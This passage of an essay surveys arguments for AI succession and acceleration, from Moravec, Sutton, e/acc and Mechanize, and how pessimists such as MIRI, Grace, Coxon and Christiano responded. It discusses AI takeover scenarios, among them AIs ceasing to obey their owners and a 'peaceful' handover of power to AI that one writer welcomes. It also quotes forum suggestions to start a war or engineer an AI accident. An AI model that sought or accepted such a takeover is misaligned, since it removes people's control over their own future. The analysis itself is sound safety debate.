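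In Moravec's story, people lose control later, in space. Companies move their research to the asteroids to escape taxes and safety rules. When a parent company fails, its research division is left without an owner or customers, and it redesigns itself until its built-in laws hardly matter. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 profile for Wired, quotes Moravec's forecast of what follows: "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions." He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless".

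Moravec did not treat that ending as a disaster. He suggested that law-abiding companies might help defend the planet, but someone who dreaded the ending would look hard for a way to prevent it, perhaps by forbidding companies to launch any division that could outlive them. He told Platt that the robots would be "a continuation of us", and would no more mean our extinction than children mean the extinction of their parents. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because children normally outlive their parents without displacing them. It also depends on alignment having partly worked. Moravec expected the robots to keep many human values because people had written their first programs.

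Moravec also believed the machines were inevitable, and told Platt that people like him were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". But he thought people could do a great deal about what the machines would be like. When Platt objected that an economy run by robots seemed unstable, Moravec agreed, and said that writing the laws to control them would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

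By 2026 Hans Moravec had lost most of his confidence in control. He had assumed that programmers would write AI in modules and choose every detail of its motives, but developers instead train neural networks on data. 虎嗅网 reports that he thinks restrictions won't work very well, because these networks already get around them. He said people will have to make way for AI in any case. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern drew up *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* when the interview was arranged, and wanted to ask whether his built-in laws still looked like a plausible way to align AI. Moravec's remarks suggest that he no longer thinks they do.

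Moravec therefore accepted succession for decades while he expected people to control AI on Earth, so his acceptance cannot have come from losing that expectation much later. He still accepts succession, though the change should arguably have troubled him more than it did, because people have less reason to call the machines their children if they do not choose the machines' values. He recalled a debate in which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum said that Moravec was in effect describing the genocide of biological humans. Moravec remembered thinking that no species lasts forever. That is true, but it does not justify wiping out a species, just as the fact that everyone dies does not justify murder.

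### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error from rewards. In an interview with Patel, he argued that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". He gave four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
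3. They will not stop at human-level AI, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The first three steps state the inevitability belief. One would expect the fourth to include a claim about alignment, because greater intelligence does not always bring power over the people it serves. The managers of a pension fund usually know far more about investing than its members do, but the members still own the money. Similarly, an AI that reliably did what its users intended could manage most of the world's wealth while people still owned it. Sutton's fourth step therefore requires either that alignment fails at some point or that people willingly give their power away. He argues for neither, and says only that all four steps "seem clear and sure to happen".

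He recommends that people see AIs as their offspring and feel proud, rather than see them as strangers and feel horrified. He divides the history of the universe into four great stages: dust, stars, life, and now designed beings. People have always made new minds by having children, he says, but without understanding how a mind works, whereas designers understand what they make and can improve it.

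This reason for pride does not fit today's AI very well. Developers do not understand much of what happens inside the neural networks they train, which is partly why Moravec changed his mind about control. Sutton expects future AI to learn from its own experience instead of from human data, but this is still training, and it could give people even less influence over the goals the AI develops.

Patel objected that kinship is not much comfort, since the Nazis were human too and anybody would worry about handing power to a new generation of them. He suggested giving AI good values the way parents try to raise honest children, without planning their whole lives. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. He accepted that people should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary, but called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the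 way one wants, because other people want something different and conflict will follow.

In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) compared the politics of AI to the politics of people, and argued that in both cases we should avoid centralised control based on fear and seek decentralised cooperation. He also wants people to embrace AI "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He doubts how much control people have over the distant future, but his main objection is that they shouldn't want so much of it. But wanting to avoid extinction is a far smaller demand than wanting to plan the future. Someone can oppose central planning as strongly as Sutton does and still ask AI companies not to build something that would kill other people.

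### What e/acc means by control

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the best-known accelerationist movement. A pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced it in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. Two months later, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) set out the reasoning behind it.

Advocates of speeding up AI start from physics. Matter can rearrange itself to capture energy from its surroundings and release it in a less useful form, and they infer that the universe strongly favours futures in which matter does more of this. In their view, life does this better than rocks, and intelligent life does it better still. They see companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, and conclude that capitalism is a form of intelligence. They think people should help this process along and so follow the "will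 of the universe".

Jezos and bayeslord call control "practically impossible", by which they mean regulators' control of a civilisation, not the alignment of AI. They argue that officials never have enough information, that any model simple enough for a human to understand is too simple for a chaotic system, and that a hierarchy fails when the people at the top are corrupt. These are familiar objections to central planning and may well be right about economies, but they do not address whether engineers can make an AI system do what its users intend.

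To argue that competition beats control, Jezos and bayeslord cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher. In their summary, average fitness rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. Suppose half of a population have two offspring each, the other half have none, and offspring take after their parents. Average fitness is 1. Everyone in the next generation descends from the successful half, so the average rises to 2. If every member had exactly one offspring, the variance would be zero and the average would stay at 1. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that society should allow as many different experiments as possible.

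The example also has a downside, because half the population leaves no descendants. That is tolerable when thousands of companies compete and the failures go bankrupt. But if a single failed AI experiment could kill everyone, no one would survive to benefit from the lesson. Fitness in the theorem also measures only how many copies something leaves, so average fitness can rise without making anyone's life better.

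When they discuss advanced AI, Jezos and bayeslord are optimists. They write that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and Jezos considers himself a post-humanist who thinks intelligence must move to other materials to reach the stars. They tell readers not to worry about "zombie" AI, which would be intelligent but feel nothing, because they expect conscious AI to outcompete it. If that were true, evolution would produce a worthy successor to humanity no matter what anyone built. But they offer little reason to think that consciousness gives an AI an advantage, and a conscious AI could still be cruel.

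One commenter under the *Notes* imagines a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her body should feed younger living things. The example is unkind, but it fairly shows that a tendency in nature doesn't give people a reason to assist it. If the tendency were irresistible, it would continue without their help. Jezos and bayeslord think regulation can slow progress, so their real disagreement with their opponents is about how fast AI should come, and they need a separate argument that faster is better.

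### Mechanize and the inevitable future

In October 2025, the start-up Mechanize argued that AI will certainly replace all human labour, and that people can only choose whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *The future of AI is already written*). The essay compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers may delay but cannot keep from reaching the bottom. Tamay Besiroglu had launched Mechanize that April to "enable the full automation of the economy" (Dyos, 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). He had co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, and his former colleagues Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett joined him at Mechanize.

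Their first kind of evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each built a jet engine in the 1930s. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876. As a recent example from AI, Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

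Rival patents for the same invention are good evidence that one inventor who holds back changes very little. They are weaker evidence that people could not hold back collectively, since no government was trying to stop anyone from inventing the telephone. They also leave out technologies that nobody pursued, because those produced no patents.

The same evidence makes it harder to claim that one company can speed up technological progress. If Bell had never lived, the world would have had Gray's telephone at about the same time. The sooner a second inventor would have succeeded, the less the first one sped things up. Mechanize can reply that automation needs a lot of dull, expensive work that rivals might not do for years. The company would then have a real influence on timing, but automation would also depend more on people's choices than the telephone did.

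Barnett and colleagues next point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their ancestors and those of the Spanish had lived apart for more than 10,000 years. Yet both peoples had irrigation, cities built on grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Similarly, vertebrates and octopuses evolved camera-like eyes independently.

Spanish and Mesoamerican societies were strikingly similar, but they also differed in important ways. The Spanish had steel, guns and ocean-going ships, while Mesoamericans put wheels on small figurines but did not use carts. Isolated societies also reached the same inventions thousands of years apart. That difference in timing hardly affects the claim that the inventions were inevitable, but it matters a great deal to people worried about AI safety. MIRI wants governments to hold off superintelligence until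 someone can align it, and a delay of a few decades might be enough. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay may be possible.

They then discuss two technologies that people seem to have refused, nuclear power and human cloning. They argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and dams could replace it. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Human cloning would take decades or centuries to give a country much of an advantage, so a single generation without it is weak evidence that people can refuse a useful technology. They argue that attempts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers quick and overwhelming advantages, and cite the printing press, British industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and strong encryption in the 1990s as cases where governments tried.

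The distinction is sensible and weakens the comparison with cloning, but the supporting cases are less persuasive. In each of them, governments were trying to contain something that already existed and was easy to copy or smuggle. Anyone can send encryption software across a border in seconds, whereas companies train the most advanced AI in enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which are much harder to hide.

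Barnett and colleagues argue that nobody can prevent a technology that gives quick, overwhelming advantages *to those who adopt it*. But an AI that its owners could not control might give them no lasting advantage. The argument therefore works best if alignment mostly succeeds, and the essay never discusses the possibility that it won't. Adding the belief that alignment is impossible would weaken the case for inevitability.

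### From inevitable to faster

Even if full automation is certain to come, it doesn't follow that anyone should hurry. That depends on whether automation would be good and whether extra time would make it better. Death is certain too, and most people try to put it off. People who know a flood is coming want more time to build defences.

Barnett and colleagues address this gap with a section arguing that full automation is desirable. They expect it to bring vast wealth, relief from chronic pain and medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives. Those benefits would justify building the technology even if it were not inevitable. The essay uses inevitability mainly to dismiss the alternative of AI that only assists workers, and perhaps to relieve the builders of blame. But if the builders are not to blame for lost jobs because somebody else would have automated them anyway, they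 also deserve little credit for cures that somebody else would have found.

If AI's arrival is inevitable, the benefits of speeding it up are also smaller. Suppose AI will eventually cure every disease, and Mechanize brings that day forward by one year. Most of the people who benefit would have benefited anyway, and the extra beneficiaries are those who would have died during that year. About 60 million people die each year, so the acceleration could save at most about 60 million lives. If AI might also kill all 8 billion people alive, an extra year of preparation that lowered this risk by 0.75 percentage points would save as many lives in expectation, since 0.75% of 8 billion is 60 million.

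This sum leaves out future generations, which would favour caution if counted, and the everyday benefits of AI, which would favour speed. It does show that the two sides need to settle how much safer a year of delay would make AI. Somebody who thinks alignment is impossible in principle might answer "not at all", and so might somebody who thinks AI is already safe enough.

### Whether the views followed the business

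Barnett and colleagues end their essay by asking, "Want to help accelerate the inevitable?" and inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Mechanize had called its potential market "absurdly large" and put the world's wages at around $60 trillion a year. Given this commercial interest, it was natural to suspect that the essay's argument was a rationalisation. Dyos quotes the head of a group that campaigns to pause AI calling Besiroglu a traitor.

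Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, made that accusation in an online discussion of the essay. Another participant had the impression that the three held similar views well before they started the company. Kulveit replied with a 2023 comment in which Barnett described how he thought AI was most likely to go wrong. People would use AI to automate labour until robots and AI produced nearly everything, then retire and leave AI in charge. The AIs would obey at first, but their values would drift and they would eventually stop listening, leaving humans powerless or extinct. Barnett called this "somewhat likely" and very bad, and was not sure what to do about it, since it could happen even with nearly perfect alignment.

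In the 2023 comment, Barnett put the chance below 50% mainly because no AI would need to deceive anyone in this scenario, so people could use AI to foresee the danger and work out how to avoid it. Kulveit found it telling that Barnett had once known how people might avert such an outcome, but two years later signed an essay that called automation inevitable and good without mentioning that people might avert it.

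Barnett replied that his views had changed, but less than Kulveit inferred. He still largely agreed with the old comment and thought he had chosen the word "disempowerment" badly. He objects to AIs seizing power by force, but thinks it would probably be good, or at least neutral, for people to hand power over gradually through law and trade, and he hopes his work will bring that about. He quoted another of his 2023 comments, where he had already written that a peaceful AI takeover would be good. He thinks a violent takeover is unlikely and that a pause would not make it much less likely. Even if a pause did help, he would accept the risk for the sake of the lives that faster AI could save.

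Somebody asked what would happen if AIs legally bought up farmland until people could not feed themselves. Barnett agreed that mass destitution would be bad whoever caused it, but he expects so much wealth that people could live on dividends, welfare, charity, help from relatives and the few jobs where customers prefer a human. This seems too confident, because most of those sources of income depend on people keeping property or political power, which they would be handing over.

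The second comment from 2023 is the best evidence in Barnett's favour, since it shows that he welcomed one kind of AI takeover about two years before Mechanize existed. The first shows that he also had a kind of worry about gradual loss of power that is absent from the essay. Both comments are consistent with someone who sincerely believed in automation, then found the belief easier to hold and the doubts easier to omit once he worked for a company that depended on it. The comments concern only Barnett and show little about Besiroglu or Erdil.

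Neither version of the dispute involves the belief that alignment is impossible. In 2023 Barnett feared a bad outcome despite good alignment, and in his reply he expects a good one. Around the time of the launch, Besiroglu and Erdil also said they did not expect AI to be able to do everything a remote worker does until about 2040 to 2045. Speeding up automation looks much less dangerous to people who think superintelligence is that far away than to those who expect it within a few years.

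### Two writers who do start from impossibility

People who start from the belief that nobody can align AI and still favour building it are harder to find. One responded on the Effective Altruism Forum to the March 2023 open letter asking for a pause. The author did not think people could align future AI, but had never tried to hinder alignment researchers, who seemed harmless and might turn out to be right. The author objected once those researchers began asking governments to slow AI down.

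The author gives two reasons for thinking alignment is impossible. People disagree about values, so an AI could at best follow one group's values and disappoint everyone else. And nothing anyone does today can stop an AI's values from changing later, so alignment only postpones the problem. The author also argues that technology has reduced human suffering more than anything else, so a delay would postpone further relief. Finally, the author believes the research is inevitable, because only a benevolent dictator who put everyone in prison could stop it, and governments would break their own rules and continue in secret.

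In this argument, the belief that alignment is impossible does affect the conclusion. The author writes that a reasonable path to alignment would make such delays much more acceptable. Without one, a delay has a downside and doesn't improve safety. But the belief doesn't support the conclusion by itself, because people could still try to prevent superintelligence altogether. The author rules that out by calling AI unstoppable. The author also treats catastrophe as possible, not certain, and thinks AI would do a great deal of good if it didn't kill us. A reader who thought alignment was impossible and death was certain would have no such benefit to weigh against the delay.

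A commenter replied that a delay could also give society time to prepare for job losses. The author called this a much sounder argument than trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, but still not enough to justify slowing down. So in this exchange the author opposes slowing down but does not call for speeding up.

The other example comes from a 2021 LessWrong discussion. *What would we do if alignment were futile?* asks readers to suppose that AGI is coming soon and nobody will be able to align it in time. One commenter suggested trying to design the best possible "unaligned" AGI. The commenter reasoned that if something is going to eat us, it would be better for it to go on to explore the universe in interesting ways, and preferably enjoy it, than to be "Clippy", the imaginary AI that cares only about making paperclips.

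The commenter reaches the succession view through despair. The proposal to make an AI curious and happy makes more sense if some goals are much easier to instil than others. Perhaps developers who could not get an AI to care about people could still get it to value variety or discovery. Otherwise the proposal seems to contradict itself, because it requires giving an AI particular goals and feelings, which is close to what the commenter supposes nobody can do.

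Another participant warned that the attempt could create s-risks, or risks of suffering on a vast scale. An AI that feels nothing cannot suffer, but if developers tried to make one happy and got it slightly wrong, it might be miserable and make billions of copies of itself. People who do not know how to align AI should therefore avoid making it conscious if they can. The commenter answered "Point taken", but doubted that anyone could tell which systems would be conscious. That doubt counts against both the proposal and the warning, since nobody can reliably avoid consciousness without knowing what produces it. The warning is still a reason not to try to give AI feelings.

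The commenter also admitted overlooking the original post's suggestions for delaying AI. A third participant would much rather live in a world without technological progress than be eaten by a machine that proves interesting theorems. As long as delay is possible, it is a much better choice than designing a pleasant replacement, even for someone who has given up on alignment.

### How often despair is the reason

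Other prominent opponents of slowing down fit the same pattern. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed "existential risk" among the enemies of progress in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (Wright, 2026, *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*). He regards existential risk as a bad idea rather than a real danger, so it gives him no reason to despair. The investor Peter Thiel fears a different catastrophe, an Antichrist who would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". When the heads of three AI companies supported a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump called it a "SICK conspiracy" to benefit China. His objection depends on rivalry between countries and assumes that the country leading in AI benefits from its lead.

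Some accelerationists are pessimistic about a world without AI. They argue that an asteroid, a supervolcano or some other disaster will eventually destroy humanity if it stops advancing, and that only better technology can prevent this. Their argument justifies haste only if such a disaster is likely to strike before people can make AI safer, and asteroids large enough to kill everyone are extremely rare.

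The five main texts or bodies of work are by Moravec, Sutton, Jezos and bayeslord (the founders of e/acc), Andreessen, and Barnett and colleagues. None began from the belief that alignment is impossible. Moravec, Andreessen, and Barnett and colleagues were chiefly optimistic about what AI would bring. Sutton, Jezos and bayeslord were also optimistic, but relied more on a dislike of centralised control. Only the two forum writers started from the belief that alignment is impossible. One opposed slowing AI down and the other wanted a better successor to humanity, but neither asked for AI to come sooner.

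Seven cases cannot show how common despair is among accelerationists. Famous texts tend to be hopeful because hope attracts followers, and someone who privately expected AI to kill everyone and wanted it soon would have good reasons not to publish. Still, the published arguments fit the decision model's prediction that a person who favours acceleration will either expect AI to be safe enough or value it as a successor.

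Wright gives a darker account, in which a wish to escape the limits of biology motivated the technology industry to build superhuman machines "no matter the risk". This describes Moravec fairly well but Barnett less well, since Barnett defends his choice by weighing the risk and judging it small. Strong evidence that alignment was failing ought to make Barnett reconsider, because his case depends on the outcome being good for people, though such evidence did not make Moravec reconsider.

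## Pessimists who campaigned for a ban, resigned or gave up

The commenter who wanted AI to replace humanity in a more interesting way was replying to *What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a November 2021 post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. The post was mostly about preventing the disaster. Yudkowsky had just described humanity's position as "incredibly grim". The post's author did not know whether he was right, but asked what people should do if he was.

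### What pessimists proposed in 2021

The author still thought people could avoid catastrophe, and suggested spending far more on research while delaying AGI. The author guessed that the world spent $100 million a year on alignment research, and assumed that progress rises with the square root of spending. Spending 20 times as much would then make research about 4.5 times as fast (√20 ≈ 4.47), so five years of research would achieve what would otherwise take about 22. The author admitted making up the numbers. The square-root rule also depends on money being the main thing researchers lack. If they lack a promising idea, as Yudkowsky thought, a bigger budget may only add researchers who are also stuck.

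The author wanted respected figures to persuade OpenAI's leaders to delay AGI. He or she thought researchers who truly expected AGI to destroy the world would not deploy it. The United States could impose export controls, which can cover source code and technical data as well as hardware. It could also use its measures against nuclear proliferation, from sanctions to war. The author also listed public opinion, but called it "a dangerous instrument".

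The commenters worried mostly that pessimism would make people think badly. Few predicted that it would stop people from acting. One recalled that Lord Kelvin had declared the workings of living things infinitely beyond science when he just didn't know how to study them. The same commenter warned that calling a problem hard creates "mental blocks" to obvious solutions. The author agreed, and added that a false belief in doom could lead people to waste money and make innocent researchers' lives worse.

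One commenter does reach fatalism. If convinced that any AGI would destroy the world, they would want governments to dismantle supercomputers, close chip factories and confiscate every games console. But the commenter thinks governments would never coordinate on this, and concludes that if alignment is impossible, "we might just be doomed". Only this combination of beliefs supports fatalism in the decision model, and the despair comes as much from ruling out coordination as from supposing that alignment is impossible.

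Other participants proposed actions that were harmful in themselves. One said that anyone who accepted Yudkowsky's premises and judged acts only by their consequences should try to start a nuclear war between the United States and China, since it would probably leave survivors. Another replied that a war would only delay the problem and leave civilisation less able to solve it. A third suggested steering AI research towards an accident bad enough to alarm governments but not to kill everyone. Although these were idle remarks on a forum, they show a danger besides giving up, because someone who expects everyone to die can make almost any alternative look better.

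According to a notice now on the post, it predates ChatGPT and its author no longer endorses it. The notice doesn't explain why. The author may have become more hopeful about alignment, become less hopeful about the proposals, or come to regret the post's arithmetic. One of the proposals came about in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, though its stated concern was China's military, not misaligned AI.

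### MIRI's research and "Death with Dignity"

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to build superintelligence as soon as possible. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. Within a few years he had decided that it would not, so the institute turned to making AI safe, long before it called for a ban.

For most of the next two decades, MIRI's researchers worked on mathematical questions, such as how a system could reason about a world that contains the system itself, or accept correction without resisting. In 2017 they began a new line of research and kept most of the results private. In December 2020, MIRI announced that this work had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus.

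Yudkowsky's grim remarks came eleven months later, and some readers took them to be grimmer than they were. *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* (2021), by someone who basically agreed with him, says that people were turning "very dire" into "hopeless", and "we aren't anywhere near on track" into "let's give up on alignment". People make the same kind of mistake when they remember a p(doom) but forget the condition attached to it.

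Yudkowsky's April Fool's post of 2022, usually known as "Death with Dignity", was partly an attempt to deal with such despair. Its pessimism was real, and the joke was mostly in the title. He advised people who no longer expected to succeed to stop measuring themselves by success and try instead to raise the log odds of humanity's survival. The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of survival, and doubling them adds one bit to their logarithm. Raising the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 therefore adds about as much as raising it from one third to one half (odds of 1:2 to 1:1).

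The second improvement is more than a thousand times as large when measured in ordinary probability. A person choosing between two sure improvements would pick the same one on either measure, because log odds rise whenever probability does. The measure affects only how worthwhile a small improvement feels when success is very unlikely.

*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* defends the post on the grounds that a goal people can make progress on might keep them working. It points out that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, instead of doing whatever has the best chance. They might drop alignment research and lie in bed with "paralysing depression", or spend a technology company salary on short-term pleasures.

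The post had the reverse effect on some readers. One wrote that it had brought them to tears and asked for mental health guidance, while noting that others seemed to do just fine. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts log odds as the aim and, for the sake of argument, Yudkowsky's pessimism, but calls the framing "demotivating and depressing". In card games, an out is a card that would still let a losing player win, so playing to your outs means looking for those cards and playing as though one of them will turn up.

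A pessimist about alignment can sensibly choose to work as if an optimist were right, but if every pessimist does this, nobody prepares for the situation that all of them consider most likely. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that alignment is so hard that a whole career would improve humanity's prospects by only 0.001 percentage points, and a 10% chance that it is easier and a career would add 0.1 points. Preparing for the hard case adds an expected 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009 points, while preparing for the easier case adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, about eleven times as much.

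### Grace's argument about slowing AI

In 2022, MIRI's leaders were saying that alignment would probably fail, but MIRI was not yet campaigning to stop AI. In an essay that December, Grace tried to explain why so many people who were worried about AI had not pursued this option. In her experience, they would devote their careers to a technical problem they thought they would probably fail to solve, yet dismiss slowing AI as infeasible because it would require persuading too many people.

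If a researcher gives alignment a 5% chance of success, a campaign with a 5% chance deserves the same consideration. Grace also argued that slowing AI doesn't require a worldwide treaty. People can decline to work on advanced AI, persuade researchers and funders to stop advancing it, or spread the word that it is dangerous. Partial success may also be worth more in a campaign than in alignment, because a campaign that fails to get a treaty might still delay advanced AI by a year, while an incomplete alignment method may save nobody.

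The 2021 discussion supports her description. Its participants were ready to speculate about nanotechnology that destroys computer chips, but several thought that governments would not act. They had some reasons for treating politics differently. The author feared that insulting groups like OpenAI would "destroy a lot of value" if Yudkowsky was wrong, and another participant predicted that publicity would fill the field with "political virtue signaling". A failed campaign can make enemies and cause politicians to take sides, while a failed proof mainly wastes the mathematician's time. This is a good reason to campaign carefully, but it doesn't support the assumption of Grace's opponents that campaigning is hopeless.

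OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before the essay, and political action on AI soon looked more likely. In March 2023, an open letter asked for a six-month pause. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Grace's essay may have encouraged some safety researchers to speak up, but ChatGPT's use by millions of people probably did much more to make others listen.

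### MIRI's campaign for a shutdown

Yudkowsky refused to sign the March letter because it asked for too little. In an article for Time that month, he wrote that governments should shut down all large training runs indefinitely and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Some readers misunderstood this. In *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, a forum discussion of the article, one participant had to explain that Yudkowsky wanted a policy that governments would enforce by military means if necessary, and was not calling for immediate strikes. Another supported a treaty "with teeth" but warned that this did not excuse other ideas that merely sound as extreme.

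In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent extinction, so they wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards superintelligence. A reader of the announcement summarized the reasoning as saying that people who can't speed up alignment have to slow down AI. The same reader expected the change to be difficult because MIRI had probably hired its staff for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment.

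In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, Duleba (2024) gave MIRI's new objective as "Shut it Down", meaning that major powers should end frontier AI development worldwide. At the end of that year, MIRI had enough money for about two years (MIRI, 2024). In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they defend the title's claim on the condition that the builders use anything like present methods. They propose a treaty under which nobody could keep more than eight of the most advanced 2024 chips without international monitoring. In a fundraiser after the book came out, MIRI told donors that it planned to try more things it had never tried before, and cited the book as some evidence that it could succeed at them.

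MIRI's leaders put their loss of confidence on record in 2020 and 2021, well before they campaigned for a ban, which suggests that pessimism could have led to the campaign. They may instead have wanted to keep their donors, since an institute whose research has failed needs a new purpose. But they could have looked for more fashionable research, and they chose a demand that many people in their own field considered extreme.

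The delay of more than two years shows that losing hope in alignment was not enough to make MIRI campaign for a ban. MIRI could have started in 2021, but it started after ChatGPT, when its leaders had new reason to think that the public and governments might listen. They needed to believe both that alignment would not come in time and that people could still stop AI. MIRI also kept a smaller research programme, as the decision model predicts for people who think the obstacle is lack of time.

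### Campaigners who think alignment can never work

People who hold, like Yampolskiy and *Open letter to doomers*, that alignment is impossible in principle also want AI stopped but see less use for such a programme. *The Control Problem*, answering critics in the comments, denied that even a superintelligence could control its own effects on the world. On that view, there is no point in waiting for a better method.

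Some of these people still want one kind of research, into whether alignment is impossible. A participant in the 2021 discussion reported that Yampolskiy had called a proof of impossibility highly valuable. The participant agreed, because near-certainty would compel people to invest more in bans. The participant thought it would also compel them to plan for living alongside misaligned AI if bans failed, perhaps in bunkers, on Mars or by merging with it.

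*If we had known the atmosphere would ignite* argues for trying to prove that AI alignment is impossible. During the Manhattan Project, physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion could set the atmosphere on fire, and found that it could not. If they had found that it could, no government would have had a reason to build the bomb. In the essay's hypothetical, alignment is impossible and people are able to prove it. The proof might lead everyone to stop trying to build AGI, but without it, curiosity, competition and a well-meant desire for "a powerful force for good" will lead somebody to build it anyway.

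The logic is sound, since builders who all accepted a proof that alignment is impossible would have little reason to race. But existing results about computation do not provide such a proof. The physicists had a definite reaction to calculate, whereas nobody has an equally definite description of the superintelligence that the theorem would have to cover.

### The resignation and warnings of 2026

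On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but he did not say that it was fake or that alignment was impossible. He said researchers who saw the danger carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

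Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. That makes his warning more likely to be sincere than one from someone who has already collected the money, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but worried about what racing would make it do later. He thought there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead.

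Coxon's post reached more than 100 million people overnight, though he had not expected much of a response to his resignation. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Coxon said he was leaving the industry. Five days after the post, he appeared on television to welcome Amodei's letter calling for a slowdown, which he called "a substantial step", according to ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026). Someone who thought nothing could stop AI would have had little reason to welcome the letter, so Coxon is a poor example of fatalism even though he quit.

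*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention after Coxon's post, which increased when the chief executives called for a slowdown. Amodei's letter came only four days after the post, but the post may not have prompted it, because Amodei had other reasons, including the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, answered Coxon publicly the next day. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one.

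Hubinger was an employee when he wrote this and gave no sign that he would leave. His other writing helps explain why. His essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is "quite positive" about the alignment of current models and worried about future ones. He has also worked on "model organisms", AI systems that researchers deliberately make misaligned so they can test remedies on them. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes him as valuing them because they provide "a testing ground for iteration". A person who expected every remedy to fail would have little use for them. Hubinger and Coxon hold similar views on the size of the danger and differ mainly over whether working inside a company helps.

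Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's post and explained why a few days after it. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. He was joining METR, an independent organisation that tests how safe companies' AI systems are, to continue working on safety.

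By contrast, Christiano returned to OpenAI, which he had left in 2021. On 9 September he joined the board of its nonprofit and the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano (2026) says in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". In a footnote he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three.

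Two months later he was more worried. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems would be in charge and that people who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. If development went on as fast as possible, he thought the chance was "something like a coin flip". On a podcast a week later, he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three unless developers slowed down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

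The coin-flip estimate isn't directly comparable with September's 15%, because the 15% took everything into account, including the possibility that people would slow down, while the coin-flip estimate assumed that they would not. The estimates for a single year are more comparable, and they rose from 4% to about 10%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, mentions two reasons, one of them the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

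Christiano stayed on the board and used the publicity to ask companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which he thought would take months and possibly a year. Otherwise, a rival could steal the algorithms just when a company needed to slow down for safety. He said that few people shared this view, but that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to one. He thought that no single current alignment approach had better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and hoped that AI systems would find a solution themselves.

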